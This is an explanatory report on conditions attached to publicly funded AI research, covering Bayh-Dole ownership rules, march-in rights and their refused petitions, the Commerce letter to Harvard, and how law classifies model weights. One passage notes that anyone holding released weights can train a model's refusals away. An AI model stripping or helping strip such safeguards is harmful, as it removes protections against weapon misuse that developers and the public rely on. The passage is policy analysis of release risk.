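# Public-interest conditions on government-funded AI research

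## Public money, AI research and the rights that come with it

A public-interest condition is a duty or restriction that a recipient of public support accepts in exchange for that support, to benefit others. For example, a university that takes a government grant may have to post the resulting papers online for free, and a company that takes public money to develop a drug may have to license its patent to others if it fails to bring the drug to market. Governments have written such terms into research agreements for decades. They now also fund AI research, including research on making AI safe, but the old terms don't fit it well because its most valuable product is often a trained model, a file that anyone who has it can copy, run and alter for good or bad purposes.

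The funder is the public body that provides the money or computing time. US federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research across all fields in fiscal year 2023. Universities received about $42 billion of it and businesses about $17 billion, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress. AI is only part of that total, but AI projects use the same funding instruments, and the same terms apply unless someone negotiates otherwise.

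### Forms of public support

Most research money moves through grants and contracts. A grant supports work that the recipient proposed and largely directs, while a contract buys something the funder has specified, such as a software tool or a set of tests. The U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* classifies grants, contracts and cooperative agreements, in which agency staff share in the work, as "funding agreements". These agreements are therefore covered by the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which governs who owns inventions made with federal research money.

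An other transaction agreement is a flexible federal contract to which Bayh-Dole and the usual procurement rules do not automatically apply. The agency and the company negotiate intellectual property and cost-sharing with few preset terms. NASA has had the authority to use these agreements since 1958, and Congress has since extended it to other research agencies. Thomas Woodson notes in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* (2026) that some agencies now use them more often. Depending on which side has more bargaining power, the government can end up with more rights than Bayh-Dole would give it, or fewer.

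A prize goes to whoever meets a published target, after the work is done. Conditions therefore belong in the rules of entry, because the funder otherwise has no control over a contestant who loses but keeps a useful system.

Public compute is computing time on state-funded machines, provided free or below cost. For AI it can be worth more than cash, because training a large model takes a huge amount of processor time. It also comes with conditions. Under the European Commission's (2026) model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, selected research teams can get free access to facilities in other countries, including computing systems. Generally, only teams that are allowed to share their results qualify, with an exception for users from small and medium-sized firms.

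Governments can also buy shares in companies. Woodson notes that the Trump administration has acquired stakes in companies in sectors it considers critical to national and economic security. Shares give a government a claim on profits and sometimes a vote, but they don't by themselves give it the right to use a patent, dataset or model.

### What AI research produces

An AI project can produce papers, patents, code, datasets, model weights and evaluations. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, together with the results, and they are often the main product of safety research. Researchers also gain know-how, the unpatented practical knowledge of how to make a training run work.

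A right that covers one of these things may not cover the rest. GAO found computer technology in 13,720 of the 129,643 US patents that disclosed federal funding and had application dates from 2000 to 2024, so patents matter in this field. But GAO also cites research attributing more than half of product innovation to firms that do not patent.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A toy spam filter, for example, might start each email's score at −2, add 0.8 for each link and 1.5 for each appearance of the word "prize", and subtract 3 if the sender is in the address book. Emails that score above zero go to the spam folder. An email from a stranger with three links and two appearances of "prize" scores −2 + 2.4 + 3 = 3.4, so it goes to spam.

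A training program set the values 0.8, 1.5, −3 and −2. It started from arbitrary numbers, ran through thousands of emails that people had already sorted, and adjusted the numbers after each mistake until mistakes became rare. Those four numbers are the model, and anyone who has them can filter email without the training program or the thousands of messages. They can also change the filter. If they replace 1.5 with −10, the same email scores −19.6 and lands in the inbox. Language models have billions of weights, in some cases more than a trillion, and a far more elaborate formula, but anyone who has the weights can likewise use and change the model without the original training program or data.

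Ways of sharing a model differ in how much of this control passes to outsiders. Under structured access, outsiders use the model through a controlled interface or a vetted programme, without receiving the weights. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, anyone may download the weights, whether or not the data and code are public. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, comes with weights, training code, the data or a full account of the data, and a licence that allows reuse.

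| | Structured access | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders run it on their own machines? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they alter it? | Only as far as the developer permits | Yes | Yes |
| Can they study or repeat the training? | No | Only in part | Yes, given enough computing time |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | No, once copies circulate | No, once copies circulate |

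"Open" in a funding agreement can mean different things. A university that wants to know whether a model learned from copyrighted books needs the training data, because the weights alone seldom show this. A hospital that wants to run a model without sending patient records to a company needs the weights but may not need the data.

### Who owns the results

Before 1980, according to Woodson, the US government kept the inventions from research it paid for. It held about 28,000 patents and had licensed very few of them. Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act to move those inventions into use, and since then funding recipients have been allowed to own what they invent.

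To keep title to an invention, a university, other non-profit or small firm must disclose it to the agency, choose in writing within two years to keep title, and then file for a patent on time. If it misses a step, the government may take title. If the recipient keeps title, the government still has a free, non-exclusive, irrevocable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or have others do so on its behalf. The government also has the march-in right, the power to require a patent licence to a third party or grant one itself. These rights apply only to subject inventions, meaning those the recipient conceived or first made to work under the funding agreement. In "exceptional circumstances", an agency may set different terms at the outset if it sends the Secretary of Commerce a written analysis justifying them.

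*Intangible property*, a federal grant regulation in the eCFR, allows recipients to hold copyright in the work they produce. The government keeps a standing right, known as the federal purpose licence, to use that work and let others use it for federal purposes. Agencies may also obtain and use the data that a grant produces.

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broad rewrite of the grant regulations. Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026) concludes that the proposal leaves the federal purpose licence unchanged, and Ritti (2026), in *OMB grant reforms put commercialization pipeline at risk, stakeholders warn*, reports that it would not change Bayh-Dole either. Congress has barred the budget office from finishing the rewrite before 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

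Recipients of Horizon Europe grants also own their results, and the EU institutions get free access to them for making and monitoring policy, but not for commercial use. Recipients must give open access to peer-reviewed papers, and to data on the principle "as open as possible as closed as necessary". In Britain, the standard terms of UKRI, the main public research funder, assign intellectual property to whoever generates it. UKRI reserves the right to keep ownership in individual cases and have someone exploit the result for the national benefit. This power goes further than a licence, and UKRI can use it without finding that the recipient has failed.

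### The six parts of a condition

Any condition has six parts: what triggers it, what it covers, what the recipient must do, who benefits, when the duty applies, and how the funder enforces it. One example is Horizon Europe's optional clause for public emergencies, which a funder can activate in the call for proposals.

| Part | The emergency licence in Horizon Europe |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A public emergency, and a request from the funder |
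| Coverage | The recipient's results from the funded project |
| Duty | Grant non-exclusive licences on fair and reasonable terms |
| Beneficiaries | Organisations that need the results to meet the emergency and commit to supplying products quickly, widely and at fair prices |
| Timing | For a limited period that the funder names, up to four years after the project ends |
| Enforcement | A cut in the grant, or other measures under the agreement |

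The clause has gaps. It covers results but not what the agreement calls background, meaning the data and know-how that a recipient held before the project began. A manufacturer could therefore receive a licence to the funded result and still lack the older knowledge it needs to use it. The clause does not apply to an emergency in the fifth year after the project. And a cut in the grant may not deter a company whose result has become worth many times the grant.

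Enforcement is often the weakest part of these conditions. UKRI recovers 20% of what a recipient has spent if the final report or accounts have not arrived within three months of the end of the grant, and everything it has paid if they have not arrived within six months. Recipients must also make "every reasonable effort" to see that the results benefit society and the economy, but UKRI can enforce that duty only through its general power to impose sanctions, and it has no test for when an effort falls short.

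The events that trigger these conditions vary just as much. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) attaches commercial-exploitation terms even to basic-research grants that neither side expects to lead to a product. The terms take effect only if the research is commercially exploited.

The economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, sort conditions by the behaviour they target (access to the product, the direction of the work, profit-sharing or reinvestment), by whether the terms are fixed or negotiable, by how the parties share risks and rewards, and by whether anyone measures compliance. They use "condition" only for a requirement to do something that the subsidy does not already reward and that the firm would probably regard as a cost. Increasing exports in return for an export subsidy therefore does not count.

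The US CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, attaches many conditions to its funding. The IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024) lists among them accessible childcare, a ban on spending the money on share buybacks, and profit-sharing above agreed thresholds for awards of $150 million or more. None of these makes a technology more available. Most of the conditions proposed for AI research concern access, so they need to specify what they cover and who benefits more precisely than a list of behaviours does. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* objects to ranking conditions on a single scale from strict to lenient. The objection applies to AI research too, because a condition can be strict about what it covers but weak about when it applies.

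### Arguments for conditions

The most common argument is that the public should not pay twice, once in taxes for the research and again in high prices for the result. It has wide appeal. When US officials proposed in 2023 that a product's price could be a reason to march in, GAO counted 51,762 comments for or against the proposal. About 91% were in favour, and most of those came from people worried about the cost of medicines.

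Mazzucato has long argued more broadly that the state carries the risk of early research while private investors collect the rewards. Woodson's examples are Google's PageRank, the algorithm behind its search engine, and Merck's cancer drug Keytruda. Woodson would have companies pay nothing until they recover their costs, then perhaps 5–10% of net profits until they have repaid some multiple of the public investment, then something like 20% for blockbusters. The idea dates back at least to the Senate's version of Bayh-Dole, which contained a repayment clause that Congress left out of the final law. Critics answer that the public already collects its return through taxes and higher productivity. Royalties also don't help a scientist who needs the dataset, because the money goes to the treasury.

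That scientist has a better argument, which is that using knowledge does not use it up. One laboratory's use of a dataset leaves just as much for the next, so excluding others after the public has paid for the work wastes part of its value. Congress took some account of this in 2000, when it amended the aims of Bayh-Dole to say that inventions should be used "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery".

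Defenders of private ownership point to the 28,000 idle patents and argue that few companies will spend heavily on turning an invention into a product if rivals can copy it right away. This argument is strong for drugs, which need years of trials before they help a patient. It is weaker for a test suite or a set of model weights, which people can use as soon as they download them, although someone still has to build a reliable service around them.

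The last argument is that public support makes its recipients more powerful, and conditions give the public some say over how they use that power. Vishnu Venugopalan writes in a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School that "subsidies without conditions are handouts". Mazzucato and Rodrik add that the state must know firms well enough to set sensible conditions and stay independent enough to insist on them.

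But conditions also strengthen the funder, whose interests can differ from the public's. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the proposed rule would let an agency end a grant whenever it judged that doing so was in the agency's interest. Agencies would also have to show, where applicable, that discretionary awards advance the president's policy priorities. Researchers funded on such terms have reason to want the grounds on which a funder can act written down and narrowly defined.

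### Arguments against conditions

Opponents first argue that conditions drive recipients away. All 52 comments from universities on the 2023 march-in proposal opposed it, and 29 of them warned that companies would hesitate to license federally funded inventions. No agency has ever used march-in rights, so these warnings are predictions by interested parties, though ones who know the licensing market. In AI, the worry is about the companies with the most capable models, which have large private funds and can decline public money.

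A second objection is that funders lack the skill to steer the work they fund. Peter Reid, also writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, points out that governments do not know in advance which technologies or businesses will succeed. Mazzucato and Rodrik partly agree, warning that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation. They prefer the approach of the Apollo programme, in which the government set the goal and left the method to the engineers.

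The strength of the objection depends on the duty. An agency can require open publication of every paper without guessing which papers will matter, but deciding whether a particular model is safe to release takes technical judgement that a grants office may lack.

The objection most specific to AI is that releasing a model's weights can be dangerous. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. No one can recall released copies. The marginal risk, meaning the harm beyond what people could already do with other available tools, varies by model and from year to year.

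Funders already limit openness in some cases. Under Horizon Europe, for example, the duty to share results is subject to security rules. The objection about misuse also applies only to duties to release. A funder who fears misuse can negotiate an evaluation right, which lets it or an outside tester examine the model, its records or its safeguards. It can also forbid the recipient to publish the weights until the tests are done.

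## March-in rights over patents

Congress included the march-in right in the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 as a safeguard in case the owner of a publicly funded invention left it unused or failed to supply it. The right has been among the most disputed conditions on research money. According to GAO, agencies had received about a dozen requests to use it by February 2026, most of them about the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and had refused them all.

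### How a march-in works

A march-in lets the owner keep the patent but not exclude everyone else from using the invention. The funding agency must first order the owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license a third party. The agency can grant the licence itself only if they refuse.

Before an agency can exercise march-in rights, it has to show that the invention came out of its own funding agreement and so counts as a subject invention. This can take a lot of research. Patents are supposed to carry a statement of federal support, but GAO found that some patents on subject inventions lack the statement or name the wrong grant, and that some patents with the statement don't cover subject inventions.

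March-in rights also require that the recipient kept title to the invention. The recipient has two years to choose to do so. The law firm WSGR lists two other deadlines: two months to report an invention after hearing about it from the inventor, and a year to file for a patent after choosing title. The government already has its own free licence, so an agency can have a contractor make the invention for government use without marching in. The march-in right matters for everyone else who wants the product.

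The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section sets out four grounds, and an agency needs only one of them:

- The owner has not taken effective steps towards practical application in a particular field of use, and is not likely to within a reasonable time.
- People have health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting.
- Federal regulations require some public use of the invention, and the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting that requirement.
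- The owner failed to get an exclusive licensee's promise to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the licensee broke the promise.

Suppose a university uses an Energy Department grant to invent a cheap sensor for lead in drinking water, then gives exclusive rights to a company that never makes it. A rival manufacturer complains. *Exercise of march-in rights*, the eCFR regulation on the procedure, requires the department to first write to the university and ask for an informal consultation. If the university does not answer within 30 days, the department may start formal proceedings. If they talk, the department has 120 days afterwards to start proceedings or drop the matter.

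Formal proceedings begin with a written notice to the university and the company. The notice must give the facts behind the proposed march-in and the field of use, here water testing, in which the department may require a licence. They then have 30 days to object. If they raise a genuine dispute about the facts, an official holds a hearing, where they can bring lawyers, present witnesses and confront the department's witnesses. The official must close the hearing to the public, including the rival that wants the licence, whenever the evidence concerns efforts to use the invention. Both sides then have 30 days to argue about the findings. The head of the department must decide within 90 days of the end of fact-finding or of oral argument, whichever comes later. If the department misses that deadline, the case lapses and the department can't march in on the same facts.

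If everyone takes the full time, these limits add up to about ten months, not counting the hearing, which has no deadline. The university or the company then has 60 days to appeal to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims against the US government. Congress added this appeal in 1984. Under the statute, an appeal suspends the licence if the case is about an unused invention or a public-use rule, but not if it is about a health need or US manufacturing. The regulation suspends every unfavourable decision until the appeals are over, which prevents a licence from taking effect at once in a health emergency, as the statute would allow.

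The rival in this example would get a licence on terms that are "reasonable under the circumstances", which can include a royalty. The licence would cover only the patent, so the company could keep its know-how, its test data and any other patents it holds on the sensor.

### Four refusals

Most petitions have gone to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides about 43% of all federal research money.

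The first prominent march-in petition came in 1997 from CellPro, a small company that sold a device for separating stem cells from bone marrow for cancer patients' transplants. Johns Hopkins University owned the underlying patents, and Baxter, a much larger company, was developing a competing device under licence. Hopkins and its licensees won a patent suit against CellPro, which then asked the government to march in so that it could keep selling its device. NIH refused. It found that Baxter was taking effective steps to bring the technology into use, since it already sold its device in Europe and had applied for US approval. NIH also found that patients would not go without a device, because CellPro could keep supplying its own until regulators approved Baxter's.

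In December 2003, Abbott raised the US price of Norvir, an HIV drug it had developed with some help from an NIH grant, by about 400%. Essential Inventions, a non-profit, responded by asking NIH to use its march-in rights to license generic manufacturers. NIH refused in 2004, reasoning that Abbott had achieved practical application and met the health need because the drug was on the market and doctors were prescribing it widely. NIH considered drug prices a matter for Congress.

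Fabrazyme treats Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder in which the body lacks an enzyme. In 2009 a virus contaminated the factory where Genzyme made the drug, and the company had to ration it. In 2010 several patients petitioned NIH to license other companies to make it. NIH refused because another manufacturer would have needed years of testing and regulatory approval before it could supply anyone, and Genzyme expected to restore production by then.

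Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. Between 2016 and 2021, petitioners asked HHS and the Defense Department to march in on three patents from federally funded research at the University of California, arguing that Xtandi was not available on "reasonable terms". One person GAO interviewed said the drug cost some US patients around $190,000 in 2022 and between $30,000 and $57,000 in other rich countries. Both departments refused. In its March 2023 decision, HHS reasoned that the drug was widely available, and that a march-in would do little to lower the price because the proceedings would use up much of the patents' remaining life.

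The Norvir and Xtandi decisions both treat a drug as available once patients can buy it, whatever it costs. A different official could interpret the law otherwise, but that would not solve the problem in the Fabrazyme case. Patients were short of a drug they needed, which is what the health ground is for, but a patent licence could not produce a factory and an approved product in time. CellPro was the only one of the four petitioners with a product already approved and on sale, and it lost because the patent owner's licensee was close to having one too.

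### Whether "reasonable terms" includes price

The dispute is about Bayh-Dole's definition of practical application, which requires an owner to put the invention to use so that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". The Act does not mention price as a ground for marching in.

Supporters of a price test answer that price is the most important term of any sale. One comment that GAO reviewed argued that a drug patients can't afford is not available to them. The statute's march-in section helps their case a little, because it uses a similar phrase for the licence that an agency imposes, and "terms" there would naturally include what the licensee pays.

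Opponents rely more on the Act's purpose. The *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024) argues that neither the text nor the purpose of Bayh-Dole authorises an agency to judge the price that end-users pay. Bayh and Dole wrote in The Washington Post in 2002 that they had not intended the government to set prices. Courts give such later statements little weight because Congress voted on the text, not on its sponsors' recollections. Supporters seem to have the better case on the text alone, but no court has ruled on the question because no agency has ever used its march-in rights.

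The executive branch has proposed both restricting and allowing the use of price as a reason to march in. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed a rule that agencies could not march in on the basis of price alone. It received more than 81,000 comments, most of them about that provision, and dropped it from the final rule in March 2023. That December it published a draft framework under which agencies could count price as one factor. GAO points out that the two positions are compatible, since price can be a factor without being the only one, but they create very different expectations about how much price will matter.

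Under the 2023 draft, an agency could consider price in two ways. When assessing practical application, it could ask whether the price or other terms of a product already on the market were unreasonable. When assessing a health or safety need, it could ask whether the seller was exploiting that need with an "extreme and unjustified" price, for example by raising the price steeply after a disaster. The draft did not define an unreasonable price or explain how to identify one.

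NIST attached eight hypothetical scenarios to show how an agency might reason. Two discuss price, one about a water purification technology and the other about respiratory masks, and both are set in a public health emergency. Three others concern drug development, but none of them treats price as a reason to march in. The examples were cautious, given that the public debated the document almost entirely as a drug-pricing measure. A patient group seeking a lower price for a drug like Xtandi would have found no worked example to cite.

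The 91% support among the public comments makes the response look more lopsided than it was. Of the 51,762 comments, 50,740 followed one of nine templates, and one template accounted for 42,587. Of the 1,022 comments that people or organisations wrote themselves, 656 (about 64%) were in favour and 366 were against. All 52 university comments were opposed, and 32 of them mentioned the effect on the finances of the universities' own licensing offices.

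Officials from ten agencies worked on the draft in a subcommittee that met 15 times. Some officials at these agencies also objected to including price because they thought it would discourage companies from developing federally funded inventions. NIST revised the draft after the comments and again in August 2024. By December 2025 it had still not finished, and its officials told GAO that they had no timeline, citing the lack of agreement and the change of administration. Zhang (2025) reports in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* that the Trump administration had not withdrawn the draft as of October 2025, although the Bayh-Dole Coalition, a group that defends the Act, had asked it to. Even a finished framework would not have been binding, so agencies remain as free to consider or ignore price as they were in 1980.

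### How many drugs the right could reach

Using march-in rights to lower a price would work only if a competitor could then sell the product, which requires permission under every patent that covers it. One academic study that GAO reviewed covered the 883 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1985 through 2022. Of these, 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, and 18, or 2% of all the approvals, had only such patents. For the other 50, a company with a march-in licence would still have infringed a private patent.

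HHS researchers found a similar pattern among drugs whose patents were still in force. They identified 63 products with at least one federally funded patent, and just 13 of those had only federally funded patents. These counts are inexact because some patents that disclose federal funding would not legally qualify as subject inventions, and others that should disclose it don't.

Drug prices overall would therefore barely change if agencies marched in whenever they could. But two people GAO interviewed pointed out that patients who take one of the 18 drugs might benefit greatly. Because so few drugs are affected, a price test also seems less likely to wreck the drug industry, though universities argued in 27 of their comments that the uncertainty would spread to other sectors. GAO found no study of how many patents a typical product has outside pharmaceuticals, so no one can make the same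 estimate for electronics or software.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Harvard

The government came closest to marching in on 8 August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the president of Harvard University accusing it of breaking its research agreements. According to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*, he alleged that Harvard had failed to disclose inventions or claim title on time, to respect the preference for US manufacturing, and to do enough to put its inventions to use. He said the government would license Harvard's patents to others or take title to them wherever it found a breach.

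Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Harvard four weeks, until 5 September, to produce a complete list of its federally funded patents with disclosure dates, current uses and full licensing terms. He did not name any patent over which Harvard might have broken the law, Patel and Yoon noted in *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard's Patents*, published in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson.

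By then Harvard and the administration had been fighting for months. In April 2025 the administration demanded federal oversight of Harvard's hiring, admissions and student discipline. Harvard refused, and the administration froze more than $2 billion of its research funding. The administration went on to use "every lever at its disposal", in the words of Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026). When the patent letter arrived, the two sides were also discussing a settlement.

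Lawyers and commentators raised several objections to how Commerce proceeded. The law firm Tarter Krinsky & Drogin observes in *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* that Lutnick skipped the informal consultation and did not give the facts and field of use that a formal notice requires. The firm also finds it odd that the letter declared Harvard in breach and then asked for the information needed to determine whether it was.

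Commerce may also have been the wrong agency to threaten Harvard with march-in. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and for a university with a large medical school that agency will often be NIH. Commerce writes the regulations through NIST, but Techdirt's *Trump Threatens Bayh‑Dole March‑In To Punish Harvard* points out that this does not let it march in on inventions that other agencies funded.

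Techdirt adds that Lutnick conflated two powers. March-in forces a licence, while a separate section lets the government take title over missed deadlines. The power to take title may be more useful to an agency seeking leverage, because the agency needs to show only that the university filed something late, not that anyone lacks a product. Patel and Yoon report that regulators in Trump's first term removed a time limit on reclaiming inventions this way, so an old clerical mistake can still put a patent at risk.

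Even people who want the government to use march-in rights on drugs criticized the letter. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which campaigns for cheaper drugs, told Higher Ed Dive that march-in might be justified if Commerce had found an overpriced or scarce drug ingredient in Harvard's portfolio, but that this looked like an abuse of the Act. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, saw no legal theory in the letter and wondered whether it would hurt Harvard, since many universities make no money on their patents.

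Commerce does not appear to have announced an outcome. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin, writing after September 2025, knew of no public disclosure about the demand's status, and GAO's finding that no agency had ever marched in still held in February 2026. The rest of the dispute has continued in court, where a federal judge ordered the government in September 2025 to restore nearly $2.7 billion in research grants. In October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer asked a sceptical appeals court to overturn that order, arguing that only the Court of Federal Claims could hear the case.

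A month later another judge dismissed the government's suit for Harvard's admissions records. Rahman (2026), in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*, quotes him as saying that before the agency takes enforcement action, it must tell a recipient about the recipient's failure to comply and establish that voluntary compliance won't work. He left the government free to try again. The case concerned a different law, but a march-in that began without the required consultation would risk a similar ruling.

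### Use of the right for other purposes

A completed march-in would be hard to use to pressure a university in an unrelated dispute, because the agency would have to prove one of the four grounds for a particular invention, and a court could review the record. Universities have much less protection at the earlier stages. Section 203 allows an appeal only against a determination, so a university can't use it to challenge a review or a threatening letter. In the meantime, the university has to assemble records on what may be hundreds of licences, and the companies that hold them can't be sure how long their exclusive rights will last. Harvard has more than 900 licences with over 650 partners. Harvard could still sue on constitutional grounds, as it did over its grants, but that is slow and expensive.

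The Bayh-Dole Act gives a right to appeal a march-in decision to the funding recipient, the inventor, the patent's new owner and the exclusive licensee, but not to a patient or manufacturer whose petition the agency rejects. An agency can therefore refuse a strong petition, or threaten a march-in on weak grounds, without a court reviewing either decision under the Act. Congress could narrow that discretion by requiring agencies to publish their reasons within a fixed time and by letting rejected petitioners appeal.

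Officials have already suggested other purposes for march-in rights. Zhang reports that two men who now hold senior posts at the Commerce and Energy departments proposed in 2024 to use the rights to keep Chinese entities from taking federally funded discoveries. Lutnick has said that the government should take half the profit from university patents, which *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) opposes. Neither idea resembles the failures to supply the public that Congress listed in 1980 as grounds for march-in.

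### The takings argument

A patent owner might also argue that a march-in violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the law firm MBHB, analyzes this argument. The Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether this protection covers patents. If it does, and an agency took title outright, the owner would lose the whole patent and could claim its full market value.

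A forced licence is a harder case, because the owner keeps the patent. Courts would probably weigh the three factors the Supreme Court set out in *Penn Central* (1978). The first is the economic damage. Harvard could say that its licensees had paid for exclusivity and would now lose it, and the government could reply that Harvard may still license whomever it likes. The second is whether the owner reasonably expected to be free of such interference. Harvard could point out that no agency had marched in for 45 years, and the government could answer that the power had been in the statute all along. The third is the character of the government's action, and a measure aimed at one university looks worse than a rule that applies to all of them. MBHB thinks all three factors favour Harvard.

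The government's best reply is that there is no taking, because Harvard agreed to these terms when it accepted the money. This seems right for a march-in that follows the rules. A recipient that agreed to four grounds for a forced licence can't complain when one of them applies, and a company that licenses the patent can find the federal interest by reading the patent. But the agreement doesn't cover a forced licence that serves some other purpose. The government would then have to prove one of the grounds on the facts, which it did not try to do in the letter to Harvard.

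### Whether an unused right still works as a threat

Several people told GAO that march-in authority is valuable even though no agency has used it, because the possibility of its use gives the government leverage over owners who might otherwise neglect an invention. This could be true, but it would be hard to observe, since an agency has no reason to start a proceeding if the threat alone persuades an owner to act. The CellPro case gives the claim some support. Hopkins and Baxter accepted that CellPro could keep supplying its device for a time, and NIH relied on this when it refused to march in. No one can say whether they would have accepted it without the petition.

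The rest of the record, however, suggests that drug companies have little reason to fear march-in when they set prices. Agencies have rejected every petition on price, and each refusal gives the next company less reason to worry. The formal procedure could take most of a year, and any licence would have to wait until the appeals ran out. Abbott kept its higher price for Norvir, and Xtandi's price stayed high through several petitions.

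The claim that the threat of march-in restrains patent owners and the claim that it frightens investors both assume that companies take the threat seriously. A risk too remote to affect the price of Xtandi is probably too remote to deter many investors, and if NIST's draft would have scared investors, it might also have restrained some prices. The two effects needn't be equal, because an investor can abandon a project much earlier and more cheaply than a company can change a price, but it would be surprising if one were large and the other zero.

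The threat of march-in becomes more believable when an administration looks willing to carry it out, as Harvard's case shows. Even then, WSGR doubted that a march-in would have a profound commercial effect, because few if any products on the market rely only on federally funded inventions and the patent owners can appeal.

Universities may already do much of what march-in rights were meant to do. University officials told GAO that their licences usually set deadlines for development and sale, and that a university can end the licence and find another company if the first one fails, though it rarely has to step in. A university can enforce these terms without a hearing. But the terms don't address price, and enforcing them depends on the university being willing to confront a company that pays it.

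## What government rights reach in an AI model

A march-in licence lets a competitor use a patented invention, but this is often little help with an AI model. Researchers publish many of their methods without patenting them, and companies keep others secret. A competitor mostly needs the model's weights, which a patent on a training method does not cover.

In GAO's data, 13,720 of the 129,643 patents that disclose federal funding, or about one in ten, are for computer technology. GAO gives a figure of 5.1%, but that is a share of technology classifications, and one patent can have several. Computer technology is also a much wider category than AI, and the data leave out everything that nobody tried to patent. Some firms leave their most important innovations unpatented because patents expire, according to a researcher GAO cites.

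A patent requires its owner to publish the invention. A company that sells access to a model through an interface can keep its training methods secret instead of patenting them, because customers see only the model's answers. A competitor with a licence under every patent on such a model would still have to collect the training data, work out the training settings and pay for the training run.

### The legal status of weights

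In the United States, no single right covers a whole AI system. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, copyright covers code that a person wrote, patents cover eligible systems and methods, and trade secret law covers weights, datasets and prompts. Copyright is unlikely to protect a model's overall design, which counts as an idea.

Whether copyright covers a trained model's weights is unsettled, but the fit is poor. Copyright protects what an author expresses, and nobody chooses the individual numbers in the model. People do choose the data and the training objective, but choosing the inputs to a calculation is very different from writing its output.

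European law also protects databases that took a substantial investment to build, and lawyers have asked whether weights qualify, for example in Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) concludes that they do not. The EU defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can look up individually. The 0.8 in the toy spam filter might count as such an item because it is the score for a link, but a single weight among the billions in a language model means nothing by itself.

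Dreyfus considers trade secret law the most coherent protection for a model. It covers information that is valuable because others do not have it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection ends once the holder publishes the weights, and it does not stop a competitor who gets the same result by fair means. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes taking apart a product on public sale as a textbook example of fair means. A competitor might therefore pay for access to a model and distil it by training a second model on its answers. It is still disputed whether distillation is ordinary reverse engineering or theft of what the first model learned. Developers try to close the gap by contract, which The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls their last real line of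 defence.

The government's rights to a funded AI model's weights depend on how the law classifies them, which is uncertain. The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions, the federal purpose licence covers copyrighted works, and a separate right covers data. If weights are none of these, the government has no standing right to them.

Weights can also contain other people's copyrighted text. In a study described on Mondaq, a legal news site, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on Haruki Murakami's novels and then tested it on books by unrelated authors. In some cases the model reproduced more than 80% of a book that wasn't in the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the weights already contained the text. A university can't license a novelist's work to the government, so publishing a funded model might be legally risky even if the government has a clear right to do so.

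### Rights under grants

Section 200.315 of the grant rules in the eCFR gives the government a federal purpose licence to "reproduce, publish, or otherwise use" a recipient's work, and an agency can also require the recipient to put the work in a public repository. The licence applies only to work that is "subject to copyright", which includes a paper or code that a person wrote. If an AI system wrote the code without enough human authorship, there may be no copyright, in which case the licence would not apply.

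The same section gives the government a right to "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use the data produced under a Federal award". This right is broader in one respect, because the government's own use, including publishing the data for everyone, need not serve a federal purpose. The federal purpose requirement applies only when the government authorises someone else to use the data.

An agency that wanted a model's weights would probably rely on this data right, because weights are recorded numbers produced by a funded training run. The recipient could point out that the section later defines "research data" as the factual material scientists need to validate findings, excluding trade secrets and commercial information. The agency could reply that this definition applies to a different duty, which concerns freedom-of-information requests, and that other scientists often need the weights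 to check a paper's claims about a model. The agency seems to have the better reading, but a university that had promised the weights to a company would have good reason to contest the agency's claim.

Members of the public have much narrower access than the government. They can get research data through a freedom-of-information request only if the data supports published findings that the government used in developing a rule or other action with the force of law.

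An agency can write stronger terms. According to the eCFR, the Labor Department requires recipients of its discretionary awards to make the intellectual property they develop available under an open licence, which lets anyone copy, distribute and adapt the work. A research agency could adopt a similar rule that explicitly covers model weights, so there would be no need to argue about which legal category they belong to.

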